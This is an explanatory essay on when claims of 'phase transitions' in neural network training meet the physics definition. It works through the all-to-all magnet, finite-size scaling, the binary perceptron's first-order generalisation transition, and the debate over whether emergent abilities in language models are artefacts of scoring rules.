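# "Phase transition" as a literal claim and as a metaphor in accounts of neural network training

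## What a phase transition is in physics, and what a claim about a network must specify

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the large-scale state of a system, such as the freezing of water or the loss of magnetism in heated iron. Strictly, some quantity that describes the whole system must develop a mathematical singularity, such as a jump or a kink, in a stated limit, usually that of infinitely many components. Researchers who study neural networks apply the term to many events in which a network's performance or internal structure changes abruptly. A few of these events meet the strict definition, but others resemble a phase transition only in that a measured curve is steep.

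A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. A single artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. With two weights of 1 and a constant of −1.5, it computes the logical AND of two binary inputs. Practical networks stack many layers of such units. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it as

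$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on the $i$-th of $n$ examples, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the direction in which a small change of the weights lowers the loss fastest, takes a short step that way, and repeats. The learning rate sets the length of the step. As the weights change, the intermediate layers come to respond to particular patterns in the input, and these responses are the network's learned representations.

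The loss often stays flat for a long time, drops quickly, and then flattens out again. The term "S-shaped loss curve" describes this pattern without implying a cause. Attributing the pattern to a phase transition is a stronger claim, and a magnet is the simplest example of what must be shown to support it.

### The magnet in which every spin acts on every other

*The Curie-Weiss model* (Kirsch, 2019) analyses one of the easiest models of magnetism. The model has $N$ spins, each +1 (up) or −1 (down), and every spin interacts equally with the average of all the spins. The energy is lowest when all the spins point the same way. A configuration with energy $E$ occurs with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. At high temperature all configurations are about equally likely, and at low temperature the low-energy ones dominate. Temperature is the control parameter,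 the quantity an experimenter varies to cause the transition. The magnetisation $m$, which is the average of all the spins, is the order parameter, a measured quantity that takes clearly different values in the two phases.

Two tendencies compete. Energy favours alignment, but sheer numbers favour disorder: of all the configurations of 100 spins, exactly one has $m = 1$, while about $10^{29}$ have $m = 0$. The free energy puts both on one scale. It is a function that weighs how well a state fits (here, how low its energy is) against how many configurations realise it, and its lowest point is the favoured state. In the derivation that Hohm follows, the free energy per spin comes out as

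$$f(m) = -\frac{m^2}{2} - T\,s(m), \qquad s(m) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

where $p = (1+m)/2$ is the fraction of spins that point up. The entropy $s(m)$ is the logarithm of the number of configurations with magnetisation $m$, divided by $N$. The probability of finding the magnet at $m$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-N f(m)/T}$, so with many spins nearly all the probability gathers at the lowest point of $f$. Setting the slope of $f$ to zero gives

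$$m = \tanh(m/T).$$

At $T = 1$ and above, the only solution is $m = 0$. Below $T = 1$, two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative, and these are the lowest points. The magnetisation is about 0.17 in size at $T = 0.99$, 0.53 at $T = 0.9$ and 0.96 at $T = 0.5$.

Close to $m = 0$ the free energy is, up to a constant, $\frac{T-1}{2}m^2 + \frac{T}{12}m^4$. Above $T = 1$ the curve has a single minimum at zero. At $T = 1$ the quadratic term vanishes and the bottom of the curve flattens. Below $T = 1$ zero becomes a local maximum with a minimum on either side, and the two minima move away from zero as $\sqrt{3(1-T)}$. The value of $m$ therefore changes continuously, but its curve against temperature has a kink at $T = 1$, where it leaves zero with infinite slope.

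The magnet is also the clearest example of symmetry breaking, in which a system settles into a state less symmetric than the rules that govern it. Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so the rules don't favor up or down, but below $T = 1$ the magnet sits in one valley or the other. Larger magnets stay in one valley more reliably. At $T = 0.9$ the top of the hump is only about 0.007 per spin higher than the valley floors, so a magnet of 100 spins is nearly half as likely to be at $m = 0$ as at the bottom of a valley, and it moves back and forth between the two valleys. For 10,000 spins the same ratio is about $10^{-35}$. In any finite system, the average of $m$ over a long enough time is zero at every temperature, so physicists average the absolute value $|m|$ instead.

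### Why a finite system has no true singularity

The reason is elementary, and Hohm gives it in a few lines. The free energy of the whole system is $F = -T \ln Z$, where $Z$ adds up $e^{-E/T}$ over every configuration. For $N$ spins that makes $2^N$ terms, each of them a smooth and positive function of temperature. A finite sum of such terms is smooth and positive too, so its logarithm is smooth, and so is every average that one can compute from it. Only the limit of $F/N$ as $N$ goes to infinity, the thermodynamic limit, can have a kink. (There is a picture for how the kink gets in. $Z$ does have zeros, but at complex values of the temperature. As the system grows they can crowd in on the real axis, and a transition sits where they reach it.)

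For the magnet, it is known exactly how the rounding disappears. Kirsch proves that at $T = 1$ the distribution of the rescaled magnetisation $x = N^{1/4} m$ converges to one proportional to $e^{-x^4/12}$ as $N$ grows. *A Self-Interaction Leading to Fluctuations of Order $n^{5/6}$* (2014) gives the constant in front as $(4/3)^{1/4}/\Gamma(1/4)$, and integrating then gives a mean $|m|$ of about $0.91\,N^{-1/4}$. This is 0.29 for 100 spins, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.03 for a million, while an infinite magnet has exactly zero magnetisation at this temperature. Someone who simulated only 100 spins would therefore see a substantial magnetisation at the transition point, on a curve with no special feature there.

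Hohm uses a bucket of water left outside on a winter day to answer the objection that real water never undergoes a phase transition. Because the bucket holds a finite number of molecules, about $10^{25}$, its free energy is strictly smooth, but the change at 0°C is so steep that it is a discontinuity for every practical purpose. The infinite limit is a method for locating the points where such changes occur. This argument is weaker for networks, because many of those in which researchers report transitions have only a few dozen or a few thousand units, and at that size the smoothing is large enough to matter.

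### Jumps, continuous onsets and crossovers

The magnet's transition is continuous, or second-order: the order parameter grows from zero without a jump while its fluctuations diverge. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, because two separate minima of the free energy exchange rank. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, illustrate the jump with a standard polynomial, which for convenient coefficients reads

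$$S(m) = \frac{r}{2}m^2 - m^4 + \frac{1}{2}m^6,$$

with $r$ as the control parameter. At $r = 1$ it equals $\frac{1}{2}m^2(1-m^2)^2$, which has three valley floors of equal depth, at $m = 0$ and $m = \pm 1$. With $r$ slightly above 1 the valley at zero is the deepest. With $r$ slightly below 1 the outer ones are, and the favoured value of $|m|$ leaps from 0 to about 1 although $S$ itself has changed only a little.

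Two consequences matter for networks. The valley at zero still has positive curvature when it stops being the deepest, so the fluctuations around it give no warning of the kind that precedes a continuous transition. It remains a valley until $r$ reaches 0, so a system can stay there long after a deeper valley exists, as supercooled water stays liquid below its freezing point. Where an observer sees the jump may therefore depend on how fast the control parameter moved and from which side.

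The jump also becomes sharp only in a limit. Suppose states occur with probability proportional to $e^{-\Lambda S(m)}$, where $\Lambda$ is a large number analogous to the number of spins. A valley that is 0.01 deeper than another is then 2.7 times as probable when $\Lambda = 100$, and about $10^{43}$ times as probable when $\Lambda = 10{,}000$. In the derivative terms Hohm uses, a first-order transition is a point where the limiting free energy has no first derivative with respect to temperature, and a second-order transition is a point where the first derivative exists but the second does not.

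Criticality is the condition of a system at a continuous transition. In a magnet whose spins act only on their neighbours, the correlation length is the distance over which spins still tend to agree. It grows as $|1 - T/T_c|^{-\nu}$ as the temperature $T$ approaches the critical temperature $T_c$, where correlations reach across the whole system. Power laws of this kind are characteristic of the critical state. When every spin acts on every other, distance has no meaning, and the divergence appears in the fluctuations instead. Kirsch shows that above the critical temperature, $N$ times the mean square of $m$ approaches $1/(1 - 1/T)$ as the number of spins $N$ increases. This limit is 11 at $T = 1.1$ and 101 at $T = 1.01$, while at the critical temperature, $T = 1$, the quantity grows without bound.

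A crossover is a change that may look sharp but stays smooth however large the system becomes. The standard example is a ring of spins in which each spin interacts only with its two neighbours. Hohm solves this model exactly and finds a limiting free energy, $-T \ln\big(2\cosh(J/T)\big)$ with $J$ the strength of the coupling, that has no singularity at any temperature above zero. A small ring can still look magnetic. It follows from this solution that at $T = 0.5$ and $J = 1$, a ring of ten spins is completely aligned more than 98 per cent of the time, while a ring of 10,000 has a typical magnetisation of only about 0.07, and longer rings have less. A measurement at one size, however striking, therefore cannot distinguish a transition from a crossover.

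### How finite-size scaling tests for a limit

Nobody can simulate an infinite system, but one can repeat a measurement at several sizes and see whether the change sharpens as a real transition would. This is finite-size scaling. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, proposes it as a test for sudden abilities in networks. Close to a critical value $\lambda_c$ of the control parameter $\lambda$, the quantity $A_s$ measured at size $s$ should follow

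$$A_s(\lambda) \approx F\big((\lambda - \lambda_c)\, s^{1/\nu}\big),$$

with one function $F$ for all sizes. The width of the transition then shrinks as $s^{-1/\nu}$, and curves from different sizes fall on top of one another once the horizontal axis has the right stretch. In the magnet the width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as many spins make the change ten times as sharp. (The vertical axis needs stretching as well, by $N^{1/4}$, since $m$ itself vanishes at the transition.) In a crossover the narrowing stops at some size. It may go on for a while first, as the ten-spin ring warns, so the sizes have to span a wide range.

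Another test uses the Binder cumulant,

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages over many samples. For a large magnet well above the transition, $m$ has a bell-shaped distribution around zero and $U$ is close to 0. Well below, $m$ is almost always near one of two opposite values, and $U$ is close to 2/3. Larger systems pass from one value to the other more steeply, and near the transition the curves for different sizes cross. In the all-to-all magnet they cross near $T = 1$ at a height that tends to about 0.27. The attraction of the method is that it locates the transition without any fitted exponent.

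Using 0 and 2/3 as the reference values for $U$ assumes that the order parameter fluctuates evenly around zero in the disordered phase. An order parameter taken from a network may not do this; test accuracy, for example, is never negative. If it varies only slightly around a positive value, $U$ is near 2/3 in either phase, and we would need a separate argument for what a crossing means.

Another check is the size of the fluctuations, measured as $N$ times the variance of $|m|$. As the magnet grows, this levels off at about 4 when $T = 1.1$ and at about 3.7 when $T = 0.9$. At $T = 1$ it keeps growing as the square root of $N$, from roughly 3.4 for 100 spins to 34 for 10,000 and 340 for a million. A continuous transition has a peak like this, which keeps growing with the system, whereas a crossover can have a peak that stops growing. For a first-order transition, a histogram is often more informative.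 It should have two separate humps, with a gap between them that empties out as the system grows. All these quantities require a distribution, which for a network usually means many training runs from different random starting weights, so they can't be calculated from the loss curve of a single run.

### Training steps, amount of data, and settings

Plots of abrupt change in networks look alike, but the horizontal axis can represent at least three different quantities, and accounts of training often conflate them.

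If the horizontal axis is training steps, the plot follows one set of weights across a loss surface that doesn't change while the data and settings are fixed. A sudden drop means that the weights have reached a new region of that surface. The counterpart in physics is a magnet cooled abruptly to $T = 0.9$ and held there. Its magnetisation stays near zero for a time, then grows and levels off at a magnitude near 0.53, tracing an S-shaped curve. This curve shows relaxation after a change in temperature, whereas the phase transition appears when magnetisation is plotted against temperature. The size of the magnet also has a different effect here. Under the usual rules for random spin flips, a larger magnet starts closer to $m = 0$ and so takes longer to start climbing, but its climb is no steeper. Dividing time by the length of this delay would make the climb look steeper. A claim about training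 steps can still be exact if it specifies a limit and how time is rescaled. Lavie and colleagues point out that even tight mathematical estimates of the drop's timescale cannot distinguish a true transition from a crossover, since both would have such estimates.

The amount of data is much closer to a temperature. In Bayesian statistics the posterior is the probability distribution over network weights after the training data have been taken into account. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, the posterior for $n$ examples is proportional to

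$$p(\theta)\, e^{-n\mathcal{L}(\theta)},$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the distribution before any data. The number of examples stands where $1/T$ stands in the magnet, so adding data resembles cooling. With few examples, a broad region of mediocre weights can hold most of the probability; with more, a small region of better weights can overtake it. Each point on such a plot belongs to a separate data set and a separate posterior. Lavie and colleagues work on this axis, and they treat the question of which solution the posterior favours separately from the question of whether training reaches it. The confusion with steps arises most easily when a network sees each example only once, since steps and data then advance together. Even so, a posterior covers all possible weights, and gradient descent follows a single path.

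The remaining axis is a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate or model size, so each point is a finished run. The learning rate is a natural control parameter. Model size is more awkward because it is often the quantity that goes to infinity in the limit, in which case it cannot also be the control parameter. Theorists avoid this problem by varying a ratio, such as the number of examples per weight, while both numbers grow. Zhao treats model scale and training time as separate axes along which an ability may appear, and a result on one does not carry over to the other without further argument.

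### What makes a claim literal

A phase transition does not require heat or matter. Hohm presents statistical physics as a branch of probability theory, in which "energy" is any real-valued function on a set of configurations and "temperature" is a parameter of the resulting distribution. The variables can therefore represent neurons instead of spins. If a network has a well-defined order parameter, and its behaviour becomes singular in a stated limit, the network has a phase transition in the same sense as the magnet.

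The conditions still have to hold, and a table of analogies does not show that they do. Huang and Deng offer such a table, with the loss as energy, the weights as microscopic components and the noise of training as an effective temperature. They add that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, since it depends on the data and can shift as the training procedure changes. The noise in gradient descent depends on the weights and is stronger in some directions than in others, so training need not settle into the distribution $e^{-E/T}$ that describes the magnet. Neurons that start out statistically alike often take on specialised roles, which resembles symmetry breaking, but Huang and Deng caution that the right order parameter, and whether any sharp transition exists, depend on the model. The best-known case where researchers disagree about whether the conditions hold is grokking, in which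 a network abruptly begins to answer unseen examples correctly long after it has fitted its training data.

Four questions sort the claims.

1. What do the researchers vary? The answer should be a single control parameter, and it should be clear whether that is steps, data or a setting.
2. What do they measure? An order parameter should take clearly different values on the two sides. If it is a test score, Zhao insists that the test questions and the scoring rule belong to the definition, because a pass mark can turn steady improvement into an apparent jump.
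3. What limit do they take? A network has several sizes (width, depth, input dimension, number of examples), and they can grow at different rates. In one solvable model that Zhao describes, prompt length grows in proportion to the input dimension while the number of training examples grows as its square. Other proportions could give another answer.
4. What scaling evidence is there? It can be a calculation of the limit, measurements at several sizes, or best of all both, since a calculation concerns an idealised model and measurements alone never reach infinity.

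## The binary perceptron: a transition that can be calculated

A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sign of the total. If each weight must be +1 or −1 and another perceptron of the same kind supplies the correct answers, theorists can calculate how well the perceptron learns from a given amount of data. They find a first-order phase transition in the strict sense.

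### Student, teacher and overlap

Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes the arrangement. The teacher is a perceptron with $N$ fixed weights $B_i$, and the student has $N$ adjustable weights $W_i$. For each random input $S$, the correct answer is the sign of $\sum_i B_i S_i$. The student receives $\alpha N$ inputs with their answers, but never the teacher's weights. The control parameter is $\alpha$, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap

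$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_i W_i,$$

which is 1 when the student has every weight right, and 0 when it has half of them right, as a random guess would. The limit is that of infinitely many weights and infinitely many examples, with $\alpha$ held fixed.

The overlap also determines the generalisation error $\varepsilon$, the probability that student and teacher disagree about a new input. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, derive the relation from a picture. Each perceptron cuts the space of inputs in two along a flat boundary at right angles to its weight vector, and the two perceptrons disagree about exactly those inputs that lie between their boundaries. If the angle between the weight vectors is $\theta$, a random input falls there with probability $\theta/\pi$. Since $\cos\theta = R$,

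$$\varepsilon(R) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R.$$

The error is 0.5 at $R = 0$ and still 0.14 at $R = 0.9$. The transition comes from the curve being very steep close to $R = 1$, where a student with a single wrong weight out of 10,000 gets about 0.6 per cent of new inputs wrong.

### The free energy of a noisy student

Suppose that training is noisy, so that the student ends up with weights $W$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E(W)/T}$, where $E(W)$ is the number of training examples it gets wrong and $T$ is the strength of the noise. This is the same distribution as the magnet's, with the number of wrong answers in place of energy. But $E$ depends on which examples the student happened to receive.

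Kinzel follows a calculation by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) that removes this difficulty by making the noise very large. Each example then has little influence, so the student needs a great many of them. With that many, the fraction it gets wrong in training is close to the fraction it would get wrong on new inputs. The energy becomes $E \approx \alpha N \varepsilon(R)$, which depends only on the overlap $R$.

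The next step is to count the students at each overlap. A student with overlap $R$ has a fraction $(1+R)/2$ of its weights right, and the logarithm of the number of such students, divided by $N$, is

$$s(R) = -\frac{1+R}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{2} - \frac{1-R}{2}\ln\frac{1-R}{2}.$$

This is the magnet's entropy with $R$ in place of $m$. Multiplying the number of students by the probability of each gives a total probability at overlap $R$ that is roughly proportional to $e^{-N g(R)}$, with

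$$g(R) = \frac{a}{\pi}\arccos R - s(R), \qquad a = \frac{\alpha}{T}.$$

The function $g$ is the free energy per weight in units of $T$. Noise and data enter only through the ratio $a$, so at $T = 10$, a value of $a = 1.7$ means about 17 examples per weight.

Setting the slope of $g$ to zero gives

$$R = \tanh\left(\frac{a}{\pi\sqrt{1-R^2}}\right).$$

For $a$ below about 2.08 this equation has two solutions. The smaller is a local minimum of $g$, where the student performs poorly, and the larger is a local maximum. For every positive $a$ there is another local minimum at $R = 1$, where $g = 0$ because the error is zero and the only possible student is an exact copy of the teacher. As $R$ falls below 1, the error rises in proportion to $\sqrt{1-R}$, while the entropy grows only roughly in proportion to $1-R$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The first few wrong weights therefore always raise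 $g$, because the increase in error outweighs the increase in entropy.

Solving the equation numerically gives these values for the poor valley:

| $a$ | overlap $R$ | error $\varepsilon$ | $g$ at the valley floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.39 | −0.245 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.062 |
| 1.696 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.083 |
| 2.082 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.101 |

With little data, the poor valley is deeper. The two valleys are equally deep at $a \approx 1.70$, and above that value the perfect student's valley is deeper. The equilibrium error therefore jumps from 0.30 to 0 at $a \approx 1.70$.

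As with any first-order transition, the jump is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many weights. At $a = 1.8$ the poor valley lies 0.031 above the perfect one. A student with 100 weights is then about 15 to 20 times as likely to be perfect as poor, but with 1,000 weights the ratio is about $10^{13}$. No symmetry breaks, because even the first labelled example distinguishes the teacher's weights from their mirror image, and the overlap already grows as $a/\pi$ for small $a$.

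The same calculation gives no jump when the weights can vary continuously, with only their total length fixed. The entropy becomes $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-R^2)$ up to a constant, which goes to minus infinity at $R = 1$, so the perfect student is no longer a valley. The only valley is at $R = a/\sqrt{a^2+\pi^2}$, and it moves smoothly towards 1 as data accumulate. Other models do jump with continuous weights. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) obtains a jump by making the output switch back and forth as the weighted sum grows. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, found jumps in two-layer networks with either kind of weight.

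### Metastability and hysteresis

Above $a = 1.70$ the poor valley is no longer the deepest, but the hump still separates it from $R = 1$. At $a = 1.70$, where the two are equally deep, the top of the hump is near $R = 0.96$, about 0.055 above both floors. A student that changes one weight at a time has to cross the hump, and the typical waiting time grows roughly as $e^{0.055N}$ for $N$ weights. That factor is about 250 for 100 weights and $10^{24}$ for 1,000. A large student can therefore remain poor throughout any practical run, even though the perfect state is far more probable in equilibrium. Physicists call such a long-lived but unfavoured state metastable.

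If $a$ increases slowly, through more data or less noise, the student stays in the poor valley past 1.70 and may remain there until about 2.08, where the valley and the hump merge and disappear. Its error then drops from about 0.19 to 0. If $a$ then decreases, the student does not return to the poor state at 2.08 or 1.70, because $R = 1$ is still a valley. An infinitely large student would never leave that valley, but a finite one eventually does because the hump becomes lower (about 0.014 above $R = 1$ when $a = 1$). Between these points, the error depends on whether $a$ rose or fell to its current value, an effect called hysteresis.

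### The threshold without noise

In the noiseless case, the student must fit every example, and an equilibrium student is one picked at random from all those that do. Györgyi (1990) and, separately, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) showed by calculation that the jump to perfect generalisation still occurs in this case, at about 1.245 examples per weight.

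A simple count gets part of the way. A student with error $\varepsilon$ gets any one example right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so it survives all $\alpha N$ of them with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha N}$. The average number of survivors at overlap $R$ is therefore about

$$\exp\Big\{N\big[s(R) + \alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon(R))\big]\Big\}.$$

When $\alpha$ exceeds 1.448, the bracket is negative at every overlap below 1, and probably no student remains except the copy of the teacher.

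This puts the threshold too high, because a few unusual data sets can inflate the average. If one data set in a thousand left a million surviving students and the others left none, the average would be 1,000 and the typical number zero. The threshold depends on the typical number, which requires averaging the logarithm of the count. Physicists do this with the replica method. They calculate the average of the $n$-th power of the count for whole numbers $n$, which amounts to considering $n$ students trained on the same data. They then continue the resulting formula to $n = 0$, which is the step that lacked a proof.

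In Lucibello and Malatesta's version of the calculation, the logarithm of the typical number of surviving students, divided by $N$, starts at $\ln 2$ with no data and falls as examples are added. The copy of the teacher is a single student, so its value is 0. It becomes the dominant state when the value for the poor students also falls to 0, at $\alpha \approx 1.245$. Just below that point, a typical survivor still gets about a quarter of new inputs wrong. Above it, the poor state remains metastable up to $\alpha \approx 1.492$.

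Each answer carries at most one bit and the teacher has $N$ unknown bits, so identifying the teacher takes at least $N$ examples. The actual threshold is only about a quarter above that minimum.

### What is now proved

*The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) gave the first rigorous proof that perfect generalisation occurs at a finite number of examples per weight. With 2.0821 examples per weight, the chance that any student other than the teacher's copy fits the data vanishes as $N$ grows. The poor valley in the high-noise calculation disappears at the same value of $a$, to four decimals, but the 2.0821 in this proof is a bound on a different quantity. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin) lowered the bound to 1.44797. It also proved that at or below this value the average number of wrong students that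 fit the data grows exponentially, so a bound based on that average cannot be lowered to 1.245.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, turned the count into a bound on the whole learning curve. Above 1.448 examples per weight, every student that fits the data has zero error with probability approaching 1. The bound jumps at that point, but they warn that the error of an actual learning algorithm need not. They also cite computer searches through all possible students for $N$ up to 32, where there are about four billion. The results agree with a threshold of 1.245, which is useful support at finite size, though 32 weights are few for testing a limit.

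Much later, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the replica formula gives the correct limit of the free energy for a broad family of single-layer models, and with it the overlap and the lowest achievable error. For the binary perceptron, the formula contains the discontinuity. They computed its location by evaluating the proved formula numerically and got 1.249 instead of 1.245, a small discrepancy.

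By the standards set out earlier, this is about as strong as a claim of a phase transition in a neural network can be. It depends on the narrow assumptions that the inputs are random and independent and that the student can represent the teacher exactly. Seung and colleagues found that simplifications like the high-noise one generally predict the wrong shape of learning curve for rules the student cannot represent.

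### What a training algorithm reaches

Above the threshold, the data single out the teacher, but this does not establish that any practical procedure can find it. Checking all $2^N$ students would find the teacher just above 1.245, but is impractical beyond a few dozen weights.

Barbier and colleagues analysed a fast alternative called approximate message passing, which repeatedly uses the examples to update its estimate of each weight. In the limit of many weights, they can calculate the overlap between the estimates and the teacher exactly after each round. The overlap rises until it reaches the first stationary point of the free energy. As long as the poor valley exists, which is the metastable state of the equilibrium theory, the algorithm stops there. It reaches the teacher only above about 1.493 examples per weight, where the valley vanishes. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data determine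 the answer, but they knew of no efficient algorithm that finds it and conjectured that none exists. Methods that move randomly among students may be obstructed at even higher ratios, since earlier work they cite found metastable states up to at least 1.628.

Part of the explanation is how the solutions are arranged. With 10,000 weights and 13,000 examples, a student that differs from the teacher in one weight has an error of 0.0064, so it fits all the examples with a probability of about $e^{-83}$, and only 10,000 such students exist. The teacher therefore has no near neighbours that also fit, and a search that improves step by step gets little guidance towards it. Huang and Kabashima's *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014) attributes the difficulty of the binary perceptron to isolated solutions of this kind.

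Below the threshold, too, the students that algorithms find differ from those that equilibrium theory describes. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015), Baldassi and colleagues report that typical solutions are isolated, but successful algorithms find solutions in rare, dense clusters. Students in these clusters make fewer errors on new inputs than a student picked at random from all that fit. Because the equilibrium theory correctly predicts the error of the random pick, it overestimates the error of the trained student.

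Other procedures produce no jump. Golea and Marchand, in *On Learning Perceptrons with Binary Weights*, studied the clipped Hebb rule, which sets each weight to +1 or −1 according to whether its input agreed with the correct answer more often than not. For random ±1 inputs and many weights, a short calculation gives an overlap of $\mathrm{erf}\big(\sqrt{\alpha/\pi}\big)$, where erf is the error function. The error is 0.28 at the threshold of 1.245 examples per weight, 0.12 at five and 0.05 at ten. It falls smoothly through the threshold, on the same data and with the same kind of student, because the rule does not search for a student that fits all the examples.

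None of these curves has training steps on its horizontal axis, and the equilibrium calculation has no time variable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical mechanics of continual learning*, did train binary students of 1,000 weights by gradient descent, adjusting the probability that each weight is +1 because a two-valued weight has no gradient. During such a run at a fixed $\alpha$, error may well fall suddenly, for instance when a noisy student crosses the hump. The free energy gives the height of the hump, but when the student crosses it also depends on the training rule and on chance, and crossing takes longer in a larger network, so the fall does not sharpen into a transition at any particular step.

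## Language-model papers that use the term for any abrupt change

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Papers about these models often report phase transitions, but unlike the work on the binary perceptron, few calculate a free energy or take a limit. Most use the term for a steep stretch of a curve, and many state this explicitly.

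### Definitions in use

Some researchers use "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and reserve "phase transition" for the sharp ones. Researchers who reverse-engineer networks often use "phase change" for any sudden change in a model's capability during training, so an S-shaped loss curve is enough to qualify.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper equates this with a phase transition, which it describes as "a dramatic change in overall behavior" that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. This makes unpredictability part of the definition, but in physics, finite-size scaling is a standard way to predict a transition from smaller systems. Whether a change was predictable therefore doesn't determine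 whether it is a phase transition in the strict sense or a crossover.

Each point in their plots is a separate trained model, and the horizontal axis is the computation used to train it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models score near zero until about $2 \times 10^{22}$ elementary operations, at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models stay near zero until about $10^{23}$, at 68 billion weights. Within most model families, computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so model size is in effect the control parameter. That leaves no obvious quantity to take to infinity, and Wei and colleagues do not propose one.

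Other papers apply the term to changes during training. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, note that it can cover any rapid change in a model's behaviour, but they use it for the rapid appearance of specialised attention heads early in training. An attention head is a component that lets the network draw on earlier tokens. The specialised ones include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the predicted probability of the token that followed it. Aoyama and Wilcox date the event to the first saved checkpoint at which a score for such heads exceeds a threshold. Even a gradual rise can cross the threshold, so this rule dates the event without testing whether it is abrupt.

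A footnote in Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider's *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reads: "We will use emergence, phase change, and phase transition interchangeably in this paper."

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 20 tokens long and a test gives credit only if all 20 are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{20}$.

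| accuracy per token | average number of wrong tokens | exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Per-token accuracy improves steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.80, a model is more likely than not to get all 50 questions on a test wrong, so it can appear to lack an ability that is only weak.

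Published results show the same pattern. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent for 13 billion and 80 per cent for 175 billion. For each doubling of model size, accuracy rises by about 6 percentage points between the first two models and 19 between the second and third, so the improvement seems to speed up. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each right independently, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so the improvement no longer speeds up.

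In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this effect into a general explanation. For illustration they let the loss per token fall as a power of the number of weights $N$. Written with a positive exponent $a$ and a constant $c$, their accuracy on an answer of $L$ tokens is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \exp\big(-L\,(N/c)^{-a}\big).$$

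A longer answer shifts this curve to the right on a logarithmic axis and leaves its shape unchanged. Raising accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent requires multiplying model size by $22^{1/a}$, which is 22 for $a = 1$ and nearly 480 for $a = 1/2$, whether the answer has five tokens or fifty. The improvement looks more abrupt for longer answers because some of the available models then fall on the flat beginning of the curve. For short answers, that part may lie below the size of the smallest model.

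As $L$ goes to infinity, the formula becomes truly discontinuous, because $p^L$ tends to 0 for every $p$ below 1 and stays at 1 when $p = 1$. This discontinuity comes from making the answer infinitely long, and it would appear even if nothing in the network changed abruptly. Someone who plotted exact match against $p$ for longer and longer answers would see the curve keep steepening, and might mistake this for successful finite-size scaling.

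Multiple-choice scoring has a different kind of threshold. On a question with two options, a model whose probability on the correct one rises from 49 to 51 per cent goes from no credit to full credit. The average score over a test jumps only if many questions cross this threshold at about the same model size.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On the longer answers, exact-match scores rose abruptly with model size, but performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that would have to change. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. The researchers also reviewed the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent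 in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found over 92 per cent of them under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

These results show that the scoring rule can create the appearance of a jump, but they are less conclusive about how often it does. The 92 per cent figure would mean less if most of the tests used those two rules. Four models are also limited evidence that a curve is smooth. The two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, so a sudden change between them could look much like a gradual one.

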